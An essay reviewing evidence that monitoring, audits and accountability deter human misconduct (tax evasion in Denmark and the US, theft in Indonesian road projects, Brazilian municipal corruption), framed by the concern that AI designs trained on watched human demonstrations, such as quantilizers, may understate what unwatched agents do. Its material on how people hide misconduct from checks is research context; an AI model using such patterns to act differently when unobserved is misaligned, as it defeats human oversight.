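# How Monitoring and Accountability Restrain Human Misconduct, and What That Means for AI Trained on Human Demonstrations

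## Why would being watched change what people do?

Most institutions that handle money, power or confidential information keep some check on the people inside them. Tax authorities audit returns, shops point cameras at the till, and hospitals log who opened which patient's file. They do this on the assumption that people break fewer rules when someone may find out. Economists, criminologists and psychologists have studied for decades, mostly separately, how far that is true and what the same people would do without the checks. Misconduct here means breaking a rule or duty in a way that benefits oneself or harms others, as in theft, tax evasion, lying for money or misuse of access.

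Monitoring means any arrangement that lets someone else see, or later reconstruct, what a person did. Accountability means that the person expects to answer to someone for it and that consequences may follow. A camera whose footage nobody reviews provides monitoring with hardly any accountability. A fund manager who must explain the year's losses to a board is accountable even if nobody watched the decisions being made. Observability is how easily others can see an act and trace it to the person who did it. A masked thief in a busy street is easy to see but hard to trace. Detection probability is the chance that someone discovers a given act of misconduct and traces it to the person responsible. People are deterred by the detection probability they believe in, which may be far from the true one.

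The question matters for AI because some designs copy human behaviour or stay close to it. Developers train some systems to imitate demonstration data, which are records of people doing tasks. Other proposals let a system look for better actions but tie it to a base distribution, which assigns probabilities to actions and often models what a human would do. Jessica Taylor devised one such proposal, the quantilizer, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* explains it in plain terms. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best-scoring fraction, say the top tenth, instead of taking the single best. Actions that people hardly ever take should stay rare, and Taylor's limit on the expected harm is a multiple of the harm in the base distribution. The safety of these designs therefore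 depends on how the copied people behaved. If those people knew that someone might check their work, the records may understate the harm that an unwatched person would do in the system's place.

### Crime as a choice

The usual starting point is Gary Becker's economic account in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), which treats crime as a choice like any other. A person commits an offence if its expected utility (the value of each outcome to that person, weighted by its probability) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In this account, criminals need no special motives, only different benefits and costs from other people.

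A later essay, Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, reduces the model to one line. If *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the offender, a person offends when

$$p\,U_{\text{punished}} + (1-p)\,U_{\text{unpunished}} > U_{\text{honest}}$$

Suppose an employee who cares only about money and is indifferent to risk can gain 100 by falsifying an expense claim. If the employer finds out, the employee forfeits the 100 and pays a fine of 300. At a detection probability of 10%, cheating brings 100 nine times in ten and costs 300 one time in ten, for an average gain of 60. At 20% the average gain falls to 20, and at 30% it becomes an average loss of 20. Cheating is profitable on average only below 25%, the point at which three chances of gaining 100 offset one chance of losing 300.

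The employer can move the break-even point by changing either the chance of discovery or the fine. An employee who is caught ends up 400 worse off than one who gets away with it (the forfeited 100 plus the fine), so a 25% chance of discovery makes the expected loss 100, which equals the amount at stake. Halving the chance to 12.5% and doubling the loss to 800 gives the same expected loss. Becker showed that equal percentage changes in probability and punishment have equal effects on people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the probability, and people who dislike it respond more to the punishment. Because police, judges and juries cost money, the cheapest policy against people who are indifferent to risk would be to convict very few offenders and punish them very harshly. Becker thought that such savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth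 and nineteenth centuries combined harsh penalties with a low chance of conviction.

Even in theory, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of detection only to a point. At a detection probability of 1%, the fine would have to be 9,900 to stop a fraud worth 100. At zero, no fine is large enough. Many people still hold back when they are sure that no one can know, although a model with only probability and punishment predicts that they would take whatever is on offer. Becker's function for the number of offences a person commits allows for this by including a catch-all variable that covers the person's willingness to break the law. Much of what determines how people behave when unwatched falls under that variable, which the model leaves unexplained.

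### Sanction, reputation and conscience

Being watched can change what people do by making them fear sanctions, which is the channel Becker modelled, by making them concerned for their reputation, or by drawing their attention to their own standards. *Deterrence* (Mears and Stafford, 2026) quotes Aristotle, who thought that most people obey fear rather than shame, and avoid bad acts because of the punishment and not because the acts are base. The channels are hard to tell apart while the watcher is present, since all of them predict better behaviour, but their predictions differ once the watcher leaves.

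If fear of sanction is what restrains people, misconduct should return once they notice that the risk has gone, which can take a while. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, cites a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their earlier level as the public realised that the true risk of detection was low even during the crackdown. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reports that crime rose immediately after German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, while fraud was less affected. An occupied country in wartime provides weak evidence, but the pattern fits fear of sanction, because the crimes that grew most were those for which visible police had been the main risk.

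Concern for reputation requires an audience that can identify the person and whose opinion the person values, but the audience doesn't need the power to punish. Nagin points out that censure by family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing may harm an offender far more than the court's punishment, and that an arrest can trigger these consequences whatever the sentence. This restraint should disappear when the audience leaves, unless a record remains from which people may later learn what happened. A log or a recording should therefore restrain people nearly as well as a live observer, if someone whose opinion they value is likely to look at it. Anonymity should remove the effect even in a crowd, because nobody can identify the person.

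Observation may also restrain people mainly by reminding them of what they themselves think is right. In that case the watcher adds no new consequence for misconduct, restraint should continue after the watcher leaves for as long as the reminder stays in mind, and a reminder should work about as well when nobody is watching. Tyler's research concerns a related idea, legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that one has a duty to obey them. He argues that legitimacy shapes compliance more strongly than deterrence does, and that authorities who rely on surveillance alone have to keep it up indefinitely because they build nothing that would replace it. This is much stronger evidence that internal values restrain people than that watchers work by bringing those values to mind. People with firm standards may hardly need a watcher.

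An auditor or a camera probably changes behavior through some mixture of people's own standards, fear of sanction, and concern for reputation. The mixture determines how far records of watched people can mislead us about what they do unwatched. People keep their standards when no one is watching, but they lose the fear of sanction, and they worry about their reputation only if others could find out.

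### Deterring people and removing them

Misconduct can also fall without anyone choosing to refrain from it. A bank that catches and dismisses its thieves will have less theft next year even if the remaining staff never thought about the risk of being caught. Criminologists call this incapacitation when prison removes the offenders. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Comprehensive Deterrence Theory*, say deterrence occurs when people omit or curtail crime because they fear punishment. Once the checks stop, deterred people may begin to steal, whereas a workforce that has only lost its thieves stays honest until new ones arrive.

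Imprisonment can reduce crime by deterring people or by locking up those who would otherwise offend, and crime statistics easily blur the two effects. Durlauf and Nagin discuss six American studies that related imprisonment rates to crime rates. All six found that more imprisonment went with less crime, but the estimates ranged from no effect at current levels of imprisonment to an elasticity of −0.4, meaning that 10% more prisoners went with 4% less crime. None of these estimates separates the two effects. Crime rates also affect imprisonment rates, so even the combined effect is uncertain.

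Sudden changes in the threat of punishment give cleaner evidence. In Florida, the penalties for most crimes jump when offenders turn 18 and pass to the adult courts, but people just over 18 are otherwise much like people just under it. In a study that Nagin calls extraordinarily careful, Lee and McCrary found only a very small drop in offending at 18, nowhere near statistical significance. Hjalmarsson found that young men did notice such a change. When they reached adulthood in their state, they raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was still no convincing sign of a change in the offending they reported.

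Nagin distinguishes between police as "apprehension agents", who arrest offenders after the fact, and police as "sentinels", whose presence prevents the offence. He considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence from policing. When it works, nobody is arrested or locked up, so the fall in crime comes from people holding back. Arrest counts are therefore a bad measure of how much a watcher deters.

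### Certainty against severity

In the data, a higher chance of capture deters crime more than a harsher penalty does, although Becker's arithmetic treats the two as near substitutes. Nagin's 2013 review for economists, also titled *Deterrence*, found that studies of changes in police presence consistently show deterrent effects, while lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, reached much the same conclusion from the economics literature.

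California's "three strikes" law is about the best case for severity as a deterrent. It threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared them with people who had been tried for a second qualifying offence but convicted of a lesser one, and found that arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group under the threat. *Do longer prison sentences reduce crime?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the law raised the expected sentence from roughly 5 years to roughly 20, or about 1% less crime for each added year. Deterring one crime cost about $150,000 in imprisonment, while the social cost per crime was about $34,000.

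The cleanest test of certainty is a randomised experiment in which Sherman and Weisburd had police patrol high-crime spots about twice as intensively as comparison spots. Calls about crime fell by between 6% and 13%. Nagin also reports a review of nine evaluations of "hot spots" policing, seven of which found significant reductions, with no evidence that crime had moved to neighbouring streets. The percentages alone do not show that certainty deters more than severity, since 13% is less than 20%. But the evidence for certainty is more consistent, with nearly every study finding an effect from a moderate increase in policing. By comparison, tripling or quadrupling a sentence had a modest effect in California, and researchers found no effect from heavier federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia.

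Nagin concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters crime, which is a narrower claim than the slogan that certainty beats severity. Punishment also depends on prosecution, conviction and sentencing, each with its own probability. Almost all the evidence concerns apprehension, and nobody has shown that the certainty of prison after apprehension also deters. Getting caught must still have some consequence. In a field experiment on people who had not paid court-ordered fines, an effect the researchers named "the miracle of the cells" was that the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail gave people a powerful incentive to pay.

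The prospect of being caught deters people much more than the punishment that follows. Becker knew of this pattern and deduced that offenders must, on balance, like risk. That makes the pattern consistent with his model, but there are simpler explanations. If being caught already brings shame and the loss of a job, a longer sentence adds little to the harm. Criminals also know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the NIJ, the research arm of the US Department of Justice. They are not well informed about the risk of capture either. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, a 2022 study of actual and perceived punishment, found that people's rankings of the certainty, severity and speed of punishment do not match the real ones. But Apel's *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* concludes that people do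 respond to changes in enforcement, especially for behaviour that concerns them personally.

None of this evidence yields a single number for the effect of being watched. Nagin, quoted in the NIJ summary, cautions that deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large". Tyler puts the typical effect near the bottom of that range. He cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variance in drug use, and he reports a suggestion that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. But surveys of this kind compare people who all live under some risk of capture, and a weak correlation among them is compatible with a large change in behaviour if that risk vanished. Tyler adds that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but fails for crimes of passion, and most misconduct for gain is of the first kind.

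Reviewers since 2024 still rank the certainty of punishment above its severity as a deterrent, but they are less confident about how punishment affects offending. Doleac (2024), in *Why Crime Matters, and What to Do about It*, again finds that raising the probability of capture and consequences deters more than making punishment longer or harsher. Van Rooij, Kuiper and Piquero (2025), in *How Legal Punishment Affects Crime*, list 13 mechanisms by which punishment may affect offending, five that could reduce it and eight that could increase it, and judge the evidence on many of them mixed and inconclusive.

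Mears and Stafford go further in their 2026 article and argue that a given sanction has no single deterrent effect. Their strongest point is that certainty and severity always occur together, so a study of longer sentences measures their effect only at the chance of capture that prevailed at the time. The expense-claim example supports this. Doubling the fine from 300 to 600 stops an employee who expects a 20% chance of discovery, but one who expects a 5% chance still comes out 65 ahead on average by cheating. If most sentencing studies come from places where offenders thought capture unlikely, they would find little effect of severity even if severity mattered a lot elsewhere. That weakens the general claim that harsh penalties do not deter, but not the practical claim that they deter little where people expect to get away with it.

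Another gap in this research concerns employees, officials and taxpayers. Most of the research is about street crime and prison, and Mears and Stafford's book notes that little deterrence research covers white-collar offences, where monitoring is more often done by auditors or computer logs than by police.

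## How much tax do people evade when their income cannot be checked?

Tax research fills part of that gap, because a single tax return can contain both income that the authorities can check and income that they can't. A carpenter's employer reports the carpenter's wages to the tax authority, but only the carpenter and the customer know about a weekend job paid in cash. Economists use the term third-party reporting for income reports from employers, banks and other parties. Computers match these reports against tax returns, so anyone who leaves out part of a salary can expect the authority to notice. Self-reported income is declared only by the taxpayer, and if some of it is missing, an auditor has to find it.

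### The Danish audits

The best evidence on the difference comes from an experiment that the Danish tax authority, SKAT, ran with economists. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes the experiment, which covered 25,020 employees (a category that included pensioners and the unemployed) and 17,764 self-employed people. SKAT randomly selected about half of them for a thorough audit of the returns they filed in 2007. It did not audit the other half, even when its software would normally have flagged a return for inspection.

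Taxpayers did not know when they filed that they would be audited, and SKAT never told those it audited that they were part of a study. The returns therefore show how people behaved under ordinary Danish enforcement. SKAT audits 4.2% of individual filers a year and rarely fines anyone, because it is hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. For the study, the auditors checked every item on each return, which took 21% of SKAT's audit resources that year.

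Auditors found little evasion overall. Their corrections added only 1.8% to people's net income. But people under-reported about 37% of self-reported income, compared with about 0.3% of income reported by third parties. The total was small because third parties reported 95% of all income. The remaining 5% accounted for 87% of the under-reporting. These percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the published version (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011, *Econometrica*) describes the evasion rate as "close to zero" for third-party reported income and "substantial" for self-reported income.

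Kleven and colleagues acknowledge that the 37% rate may be exaggerated, because deductions and business losses count as negative self-reported income and cancel out much of the positive income. The average taxpayer declared about 20,100 kroner of positive self-reported income and 10,000 kroner of self-reported deductions and losses, so the rate divides evasion by only 10,100 kroner. They also had to count every inflated deduction as self-reported, because their data didn't show which ones contradicted a third party's report. For positive income alone, auditors found about 16 kroner missing for every 100 that people had declared. This better measures how much income people leave out, and it is still more than sixty times the rate for third-party reported income.

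Under-reporting found by the Danish auditors, as a share of each kind of income:

| Type of income | Third-party reported | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Net income, after deductions and losses | 0.3% | 36.9% |
| Positive income only | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |
| Stock income (dividends and capital gains) | 0.8% | 14.9% |

Some of the under-reporting was probably honest error. Auditors found an average of 4,255 kroner of under-reporting per person, but they also found mistakes that had cost taxpayers an average of 511 kroner. If honest mistakes add up to the same amount in each direction, they explain about an eighth of the under-reporting. The true share could be somewhat higher, since auditors have more reason to look for mistakes that cost the state money.

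### Different people or different income?

People with self-reported income differ from wage earners in other ways. Someone who likes risk or dislikes authority may be more likely both to start a business and to cheat on tax. If so, part of the gap in evasion would reflect who chooses each kind of work.

Third parties also report 11% of self-employment income, so evasion by the self-employed can be compared with and without such reports. For example, a firm that hires an independent contractor may tell SKAT what it paid. The evasion rate was 0.9% on self-employment income reported by third parties and 11.6% on self-employment income that only the taxpayer declared. The gap for stock income was similar. The self-employed also evaded no larger a share of their self-reported income than other people did, so there is little sign that they are unusually dishonest.

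The rates are totals for each type of income, so they don't quite compare the same person under two conditions. Contractors who bill large firms may differ from traders who sell to households for cash, and SKAT didn't choose at random whose income third parties would report. Kleven and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such differences, but think it implausible that these differences explain the whole association. That seems right, given that the rates differ more than tenfold within one occupation.

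Withholding is another possible explanation. Employers usually deduct tax before they pay wages, so an employee who hides the wages would have to claim money back instead of keeping it. The evasion rate was 2.1% where third parties reported positive income but nobody withheld tax, compared with 0.2% where tax was also withheld. Withholding may therefore have some effect of its own, but most of the drop from 16% occurs without it.

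Kleven and colleagues also tried to predict which returns the auditors would correct. Whether people had self-reported income, how much they had, and whether SKAT's software had flagged the return together explained 17.1% of the variation. Social and economic characteristics such as sex, age, marital status, church membership and industry explained 2.1%. Women and church members were somewhat less likely to need a correction. The researchers take this as a sign that information matters far more than culture, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with only wages have hardly anything to misreport, even by accident, and church membership is a poor measure of conscience.

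### Unwilling or unable

The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why people pay so much tax. In 1972 Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's model of crime to tax returns. In a simple version, a person who hides an amount of income *e* from a tax at rate *τ* can expect to gain, on average,

$$\tau e\,[1 - p(1+\theta)]$$

where *p* is the detection probability and *θ* is the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. If the penalty equals the evaded tax, *θ* is 1 and cheating is profitable on average whenever *p* is below 50%. With an audit rate of 4.2%, nearly every Dane should cheat. Laboratory experiments with realistic audit rates and penalties also produce more evasion than tax authorities observe. Many economists concluded that taxpayers could cheat but are unwilling to, because of guilt, shame, patriotism or social norms.

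Kleven and colleagues argue that most taxpayers are unable to cheat successfully. The audit rate understates *p*, the probability of detection, for a salary, because a computer checks every salary against the employer's report. Suppose someone earns 95 in wages and 5 in cash, pays tax at 40%, and faces a penalty equal to the evaded tax. Hiding the cash saves 2 in tax, and if the detection probability is 10%, the expected gain is 1.6. Hiding one unit of wages as well would save another 0.4, but the mismatch would make detection almost certain and expose the cash too, for an expected loss of about 2.4. A person with no scruples would therefore declare the 95 and hide the 5, and to an outsider would seem 95% honest despite a tiny risk of audit.

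In the general version of the model, people stop hiding income at the point where

$$p(1+\theta)(1+\varepsilon) = 1$$

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the detection probability *p* rises when hidden income rises by 1%. *ε* is very large at the point where people would have to start hiding wages as well as cash, so they stop hiding more income there even though *p* is still low.

The tax rate does not appear in this condition because a higher rate raises the gain from cheating and the penalty in the same proportion. In Denmark, however, the rate did have a slight effect on evasion. Self-employed people's reported incomes cluster at the point where the top rate begins, and the clustering shrinks once auditors have corrected the returns, so some of it was evasion. Most of it remained, though, and much of that probably reflects legal income shifting. If people could keep 10% more of each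 extra krone, the resulting drop in evasion would raise their reported income by an estimated half a percent. Evasion seems to have depended much less on how much people stood to gain than on whether the tax authority could see the income.

The high rate of compliance on wages is not evidence that wage earners are either honest or dishonest, because nobody observed them with a real chance to cheat. People who did have the chance declared most of the positive income that auditors could later establish, which is more than the simple formula predicts when the probability of detection is low. Conscience could explain this, as could a fear that bigger omissions attract attention, or the auditors may have missed a large part of what people hid.

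### What the auditors missed

Auditors can check bank statements but may find no trace of unrecorded cash. Kleven and colleagues therefore treat all their evasion rates as lower bounds and expect the true gap between the two kinds of income to be even wider.

American officials have tried to estimate the evasion that audits miss. Between 1963 and 1988 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, thoroughly audited randomly chosen returns about every three years. It then multiplied the evasion its auditors found by 3.28 to account for what they had overlooked. That factor came from a 1976 survey that relied on taxpayers' own accounts of undetected evasion, which is weak evidence for a number that more than triples the estimate. For 1992 the IRS put under-reporting on individual returns at 13.2% of the tax due. Without the multiplier the figure is about 4%, which is closer to the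 2.4% that auditors found in Denmark.

A later method, detection-controlled estimation, uses differences between auditors. If some auditors regularly find more unreported income than their colleagues do on similar returns, a statistician can use the most successful ones as the standard and estimate what the others missed. This avoids asking people to confess, but it can't estimate income that even the best auditor has no way of finding.

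The Danish auditors' findings imply that people left out about 14% of their true positive self-reported income. Correcting this figure with the old American multiplier would raise it to about a third. That multiplier may well be too high for Denmark, where auditors had third-party reports that their American counterparts lacked. Still, the evasion rate for income that is hard to check could plausibly be twice what the auditors found.

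### The American rates

The IRS's estimates for the tax years 2014 to 2016 show the same pattern on a larger scale. The net misreporting percentage is the share of the true amount that taxpayers misreported in their own favour, minus errors against themselves. It was 1% for wages and salaries, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*. For income with little or no third-party reporting, it was about 55%. MY-CPE's *What's Driving the IRS Tax Gap in 2022*, a summary for accountants, gives that figure for sole proprietors outside farming, who account for most of the tax lost in this category.

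The American 55% is not directly comparable with the Danish 16%, because it includes an estimate of what auditors missed and is a share of the income people should have declared, not of the income they did declare. It is also weaker evidence about the effect of visibility, because it comes largely from comparing business owners with employees. Business owners have to work out their own profit, which leaves far more room for mistakes and creative deductions. The Danish figures for self-employed people whose clients report to SKAT suggest that visibility explains much of the gap, but the American totals do not separate its effect from that of the other differences.

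These rates are also old. In its projections for tax year 2022, the IRS said it had largely assumed that people behaved as they did in the 2014–2016 audits, so its projection that they pay about 85% of their tax voluntarily and on time is little independent evidence that compliance has stayed the same. *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes efforts to redesign the random audits from tax year 2019 and identifies parts of the tax system where the IRS lacks the data to represent noncompliance fully. CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* reports that, in the 2022 projections, income with little or no reporting accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in tax lost to under-reporting by individuals.

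### Threatening letters

The second stage of the Danish experiment varied the threat of an audit. A month before the 2008 filing deadline, SKAT divided the employees at random into three groups. It sent one group a letter saying it would certainly audit their next return, told another that it would audit half of the people in their group, and sent the third no letter. SKAT had already sent everyone a return filled in with the third-party reports, so any change people made to it was self-reported.

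Among people who received no letter, 13.4% changed the net income on the form. A letter of either kind raised this share by 1.65 percentage points, or about an eighth, and almost all the extra changes increased the person's taxable income. Going from no letter to a 50% chance of audit had about the same effect as going from 50% to certainty. If people without a letter believed their chance of audit was close to the usual rate of about 4%, these two increases were similar in size, so the response was roughly proportional to the probability of audit.

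Most employees had little to hide, which helps explain why the effect of a guaranteed audit may seem small. The letters also changed the chance of an audit much more than the chance of detection, because an auditor who examines a return may still miss undeclared cash.

A year after the earlier audits, people whom SKAT had audited raised their declared net income by 2,554 kroner (about $490) more than the others did, equal to 45% of what the auditors had found. Self-reported income accounted for 91% of this increase, and the audits had no significant effect on third-party reported income. The letters then had little further effect on the people who had been audited, presumably because they already expected closer scrutiny.

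A letter threatening an audit is also a reminder to take care over the return, and the Danish experiment had no group that received a neutral letter to separate the two effects. Among people who had not recently been audited, there were signs that the letters prompted a few corrections in the taxpayer's own favour, which fear of an audit alone would not explain. The difference between the 50% and 100% letters is better evidence of deterrence, because both groups got a letter and only the stated probability of an audit differed.

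Later trials measured the effect of a threat separately from the effect of a reminder. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined randomised experiments in which tax authorities sent messages to taxpayers. Without any message, about 25% of people complied. A neutral reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with that reminder, a moral appeal added 1.4 points, and a deterrence message, which mentioned audits or penalties, added 3.2. A deterrence message therefore raised compliance from 25% to about 31% in total, and nearly half of that gain came from the reminder.

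The moral appeals told taxpayers, for example, that taxes pay for schools and hospitals, that nine out of ten people pay on time, or that paying is the right thing to do. No type clearly worked better than the others. An earlier version of the analysis, *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (2020), covered 45 trials and found such appeals ineffective on average compared with a neutral message, so the small positive effect is a recent and rather fragile finding. The advantage of threats is better established, since deterrence messages still beat the rest by 2.4 points when Antinyan and Asatryan compared messages within the same study. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers*, a review by a research network that runs randomised trials, also ranks deterrence messages the most effective.

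The response to a letter shows only how much the message changed people's behavior, so it doesn't establish that fear restrains taxpayers about twice as strongly as conscience. A tax authority can easily convince people that an audit is more likely, but one paragraph about schools is unlikely to change anyone's sense of duty. People with a strong sense of duty may also have paid already, in which case the appeal could influence only those who care least.

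The averages are probably too high as well. Antinyan and Asatryan found that imprecise studies tended to report positive effects more often than expected by chance, and that results bunched just above the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Giving more weight to precise estimates cut the deterrence effect from 3.1 points in their full sample to 2.4. The effects of all messages also appeared somewhat weaker after two months.

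Threatening people with an audit doesn't always make them report more income. In an experiment with about 1,700 Minnesota taxpayers, reviewed by Kleven and colleagues, those with the highest incomes reported less after receiving a letter that threatened an audit, although the drop was not statistically significant.

The trials also mostly measured whether people paid (about 60% of the estimates) or filed a return (another 20%), not how much income they hid. More than half of the estimates come from people who had already missed a deadline. In many of these cases the authority knew who owed the money, so the threat was that it would collect. The Danish letters are more relevant to what people do when they think nobody can check, because the employees who responded were declaring income that SKAT didn't know about.

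## Do audits make officials steal less?

Officials who steal from a public budget often write its accounts too, so the books can balance even when money is missing. To find out whether audits reduce this theft, researchers need a second measure of what the money bought, preferably one the officials did not expect.

### Digging up the roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured theft by having engineers dig holes in village roads. The 608 villages, on the Indonesian island of Java, received grants in 2003 and 2004, typically about $8,800, to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. The team had to account for every rupiah, so it had to report any stolen money as spending on materials or labour that never went into the project.

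After construction, the engineers dug ten holes at random spots in each road and measured the layers. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used these measurements to estimate what each road had actually cost, and counted the difference between the reported cost and his estimate as missing spending. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so his team built four short test roads from measured quantities to see how much normally disappears, and he corrected his estimates for that loss. An error in this correction would change the estimated level of theft in every village but would hardly affect the comparison between villages.

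Before work began, officials in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, but officials found to have stolen often had to return the money in public, so even those who did not expect to go to jail had reason to fear for their reputation.

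In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. This is a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. With different statistical adjustments, the estimated reduction for the roads alone falls as low as 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant. Estimates that also include culverts, retaining walls and other side projects stay close to 9 points.

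The threat of the audit seems to have caused the drop. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and theft fell just as much in villages that had not yet seen an auditor as in those that had received a first visit during construction. Features of a road that cost little to get right, such as its grade, did not improve, so the threatened villages had not just found better builders.

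Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, yet almost a fifth of the money still went missing. An audit did not guarantee that theft would be detected. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural, such as a tender that broke the rules or a missing receipt. Such findings may embarrass an official without proving theft. The punishment was also weak for officials who did not have to face voters. In audited villages whose head was up for re-election within two years, Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing. He did not assign the election dates, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

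Officials also stole in the way that was hardest to check. They reported the prices of materials accurately, and all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Anyone can ask what a truckload of gravel costs, but measuring how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up. Danish taxpayers likewise concealed hardly any of the income that third parties reported.

The villages with a 4% audit risk already had a fair amount of monitoring. Project engineers supervised the work, and the teams had to explain their spending to an open village meeting before they received each further instalment. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a guaranteed audit to these checks. It doesn't show how much officials would have taken with no checks at all, which could be considerably more.

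### Villagers as monitors

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the auditors' job. They seem to have more reason to care, since they use the road. But in Java people consider it rude to attend a meeting uninvited, and the village head, who issues the invitations, can fill the room with supporters. In some villages, Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 extra invitations before each meeting. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form that villagers could return to a sealed box.

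The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and villagers filled in roughly 140 forms per meeting. Villagers were also more likely to raise a problem that suggested corruption, though this remained uncommon. Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

This average hides a large effect on wages. The invitations alone reduced missing labour spending by 14 to 22 points but did not change missing spending on materials. Teams often stole wages by persuading people to work for nothing and then billing the project for their labour. Workers who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money for themselves. A villager who complained about missing gravel would bear all the risk of offending the village head but get only a small share of the benefit from a better road. Villagers seem to have known more about the missing materials than about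 the missing wages, so a lack of information does not explain the difference well. The comment forms reduced missing spending when schools, rather than the village government, distributed them.

Being seen by many people therefore did little to restrain theft unless someone among them had a reason to act on what they saw.

### A higher risk of audit in Brazil

Few governments can audit every project, so it matters what a moderate increase in audit risk achieves. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (Zamboni and Litschig, 2018) tested this in Brazil, where the federal audit agency, the CGU, has drawn municipalities for audit in public lotteries since 2003. In May 2009 the CGU randomly chose 120 municipalities and told their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Their annual audit risk was therefore 25%, compared with about 5% elsewhere. The study compared the 30 that the CGU audited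 with 90 municipalities that it had drawn in ordinary lotteries.

The auditors examined procurement (the purchase of goods and services), local health care, and a cash-transfer programme for poor families. The same increase in risk applied to all three, but only procurement improved measurably.

| What the auditors recorded | At ordinary risk | Change at higher risk, in points | 95% confidence interval |
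|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audited money involved in corrupt procurement | 18% | −10 | −17 to −4 |
| Share of purchases with evidence of corruption | 32% | −15 | −25 to −5 |
| Households that health workers visited less than once a month | 50% | about 0 | −21 to +21 |
| Households whose cash transfer did not match their income | 14% | about 0 | −6 to +7 |

Corruption here means faking a tender, steering a contract to a favoured firm, overpaying, or splitting a purchase to avoid open competition. Not all the money "involved" in corruption was stolen. The auditors often gave no amount, so Zamboni and Litschig counted the whole sum under inspection whenever an inspection found corruption. When the auditors did give an amount, it averaged about 40% of the sum inspected. Without counting the whole sum, the effect is similar in relative size but no longer statistically significant.

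Zamboni and Litschig explain the pattern by the consequences people face after auditors find something. Procurement officials can go to prison, and they must document each step of a purchase, which gives prosecutors written evidence. A health worker who stays at home risks at most losing the job, and can dispute a patient's complaint that the clinic was closed. An auditor who arrives months later can't tell who is right. In the cash-transfer programme, audits had little cheating left to deter, because it was already risky when neighbours and local administrators could see roughly how many children a family had and how well it lived.

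This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the punishment or the quality of the evidence. The letters also went only to mayors, and procurement officials may have heard about the higher risk while nurses did not. The confidence interval for health care is so wide that it does not rule out an effect as large as the one on procurement. The evidence of no effect on cash transfers is stronger.

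A harder problem is that the same auditors posed the threat and measured the result. Officials who expected an audit had more reason to hide corruption, and better hiding would look the same as less theft. Olken's engineers avoided this problem because nobody expected them. Zamboni and Litschig reply that even irregularities that are almost impossible to hide became rarer, such as using a restricted method for a purchase large enough to require open bidding. Hiding is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it may well explain some of it.

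Corruption also fell mainly where officials could choose which firms were allowed to bid. Evidence of corruption appeared in 37% of these purchases at the ordinary audit risk, and the rate was about 19 percentage points lower at the higher risk. In open auctions it appeared in 20% of purchases, and the higher risk had no significant effect. An auction already limits how much an official can favor a friend, so the threat of an audit has less corruption to prevent.

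### After the auditors leave

Both experiments concern officials who expected an audit. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) examines what happens after one, using the same Brazilian lotteries. Some municipalities were drawn more than once, so the study could compare places that had been audited before with places being audited for the first time. Because the lottery decided which places had already had an audit, the difference shows the effect of the earlier one. Corruption was 8% lower in the places audited before, but mismanagement, such as misfiled documents, was no less common.

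A mayor who has been through an audit may think another is more likely and so steal less. Both groups faced the same risk of a future audit, so mayors who knew the odds would have learned nothing from being audited, but the odds were hard to know. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary of the study, puts the chance of selection at 1.3% in a single lottery but at 8.6% to 26.4% over a mayor's term, depending on the state. Nobody announced in advance how many lotteries there would be.

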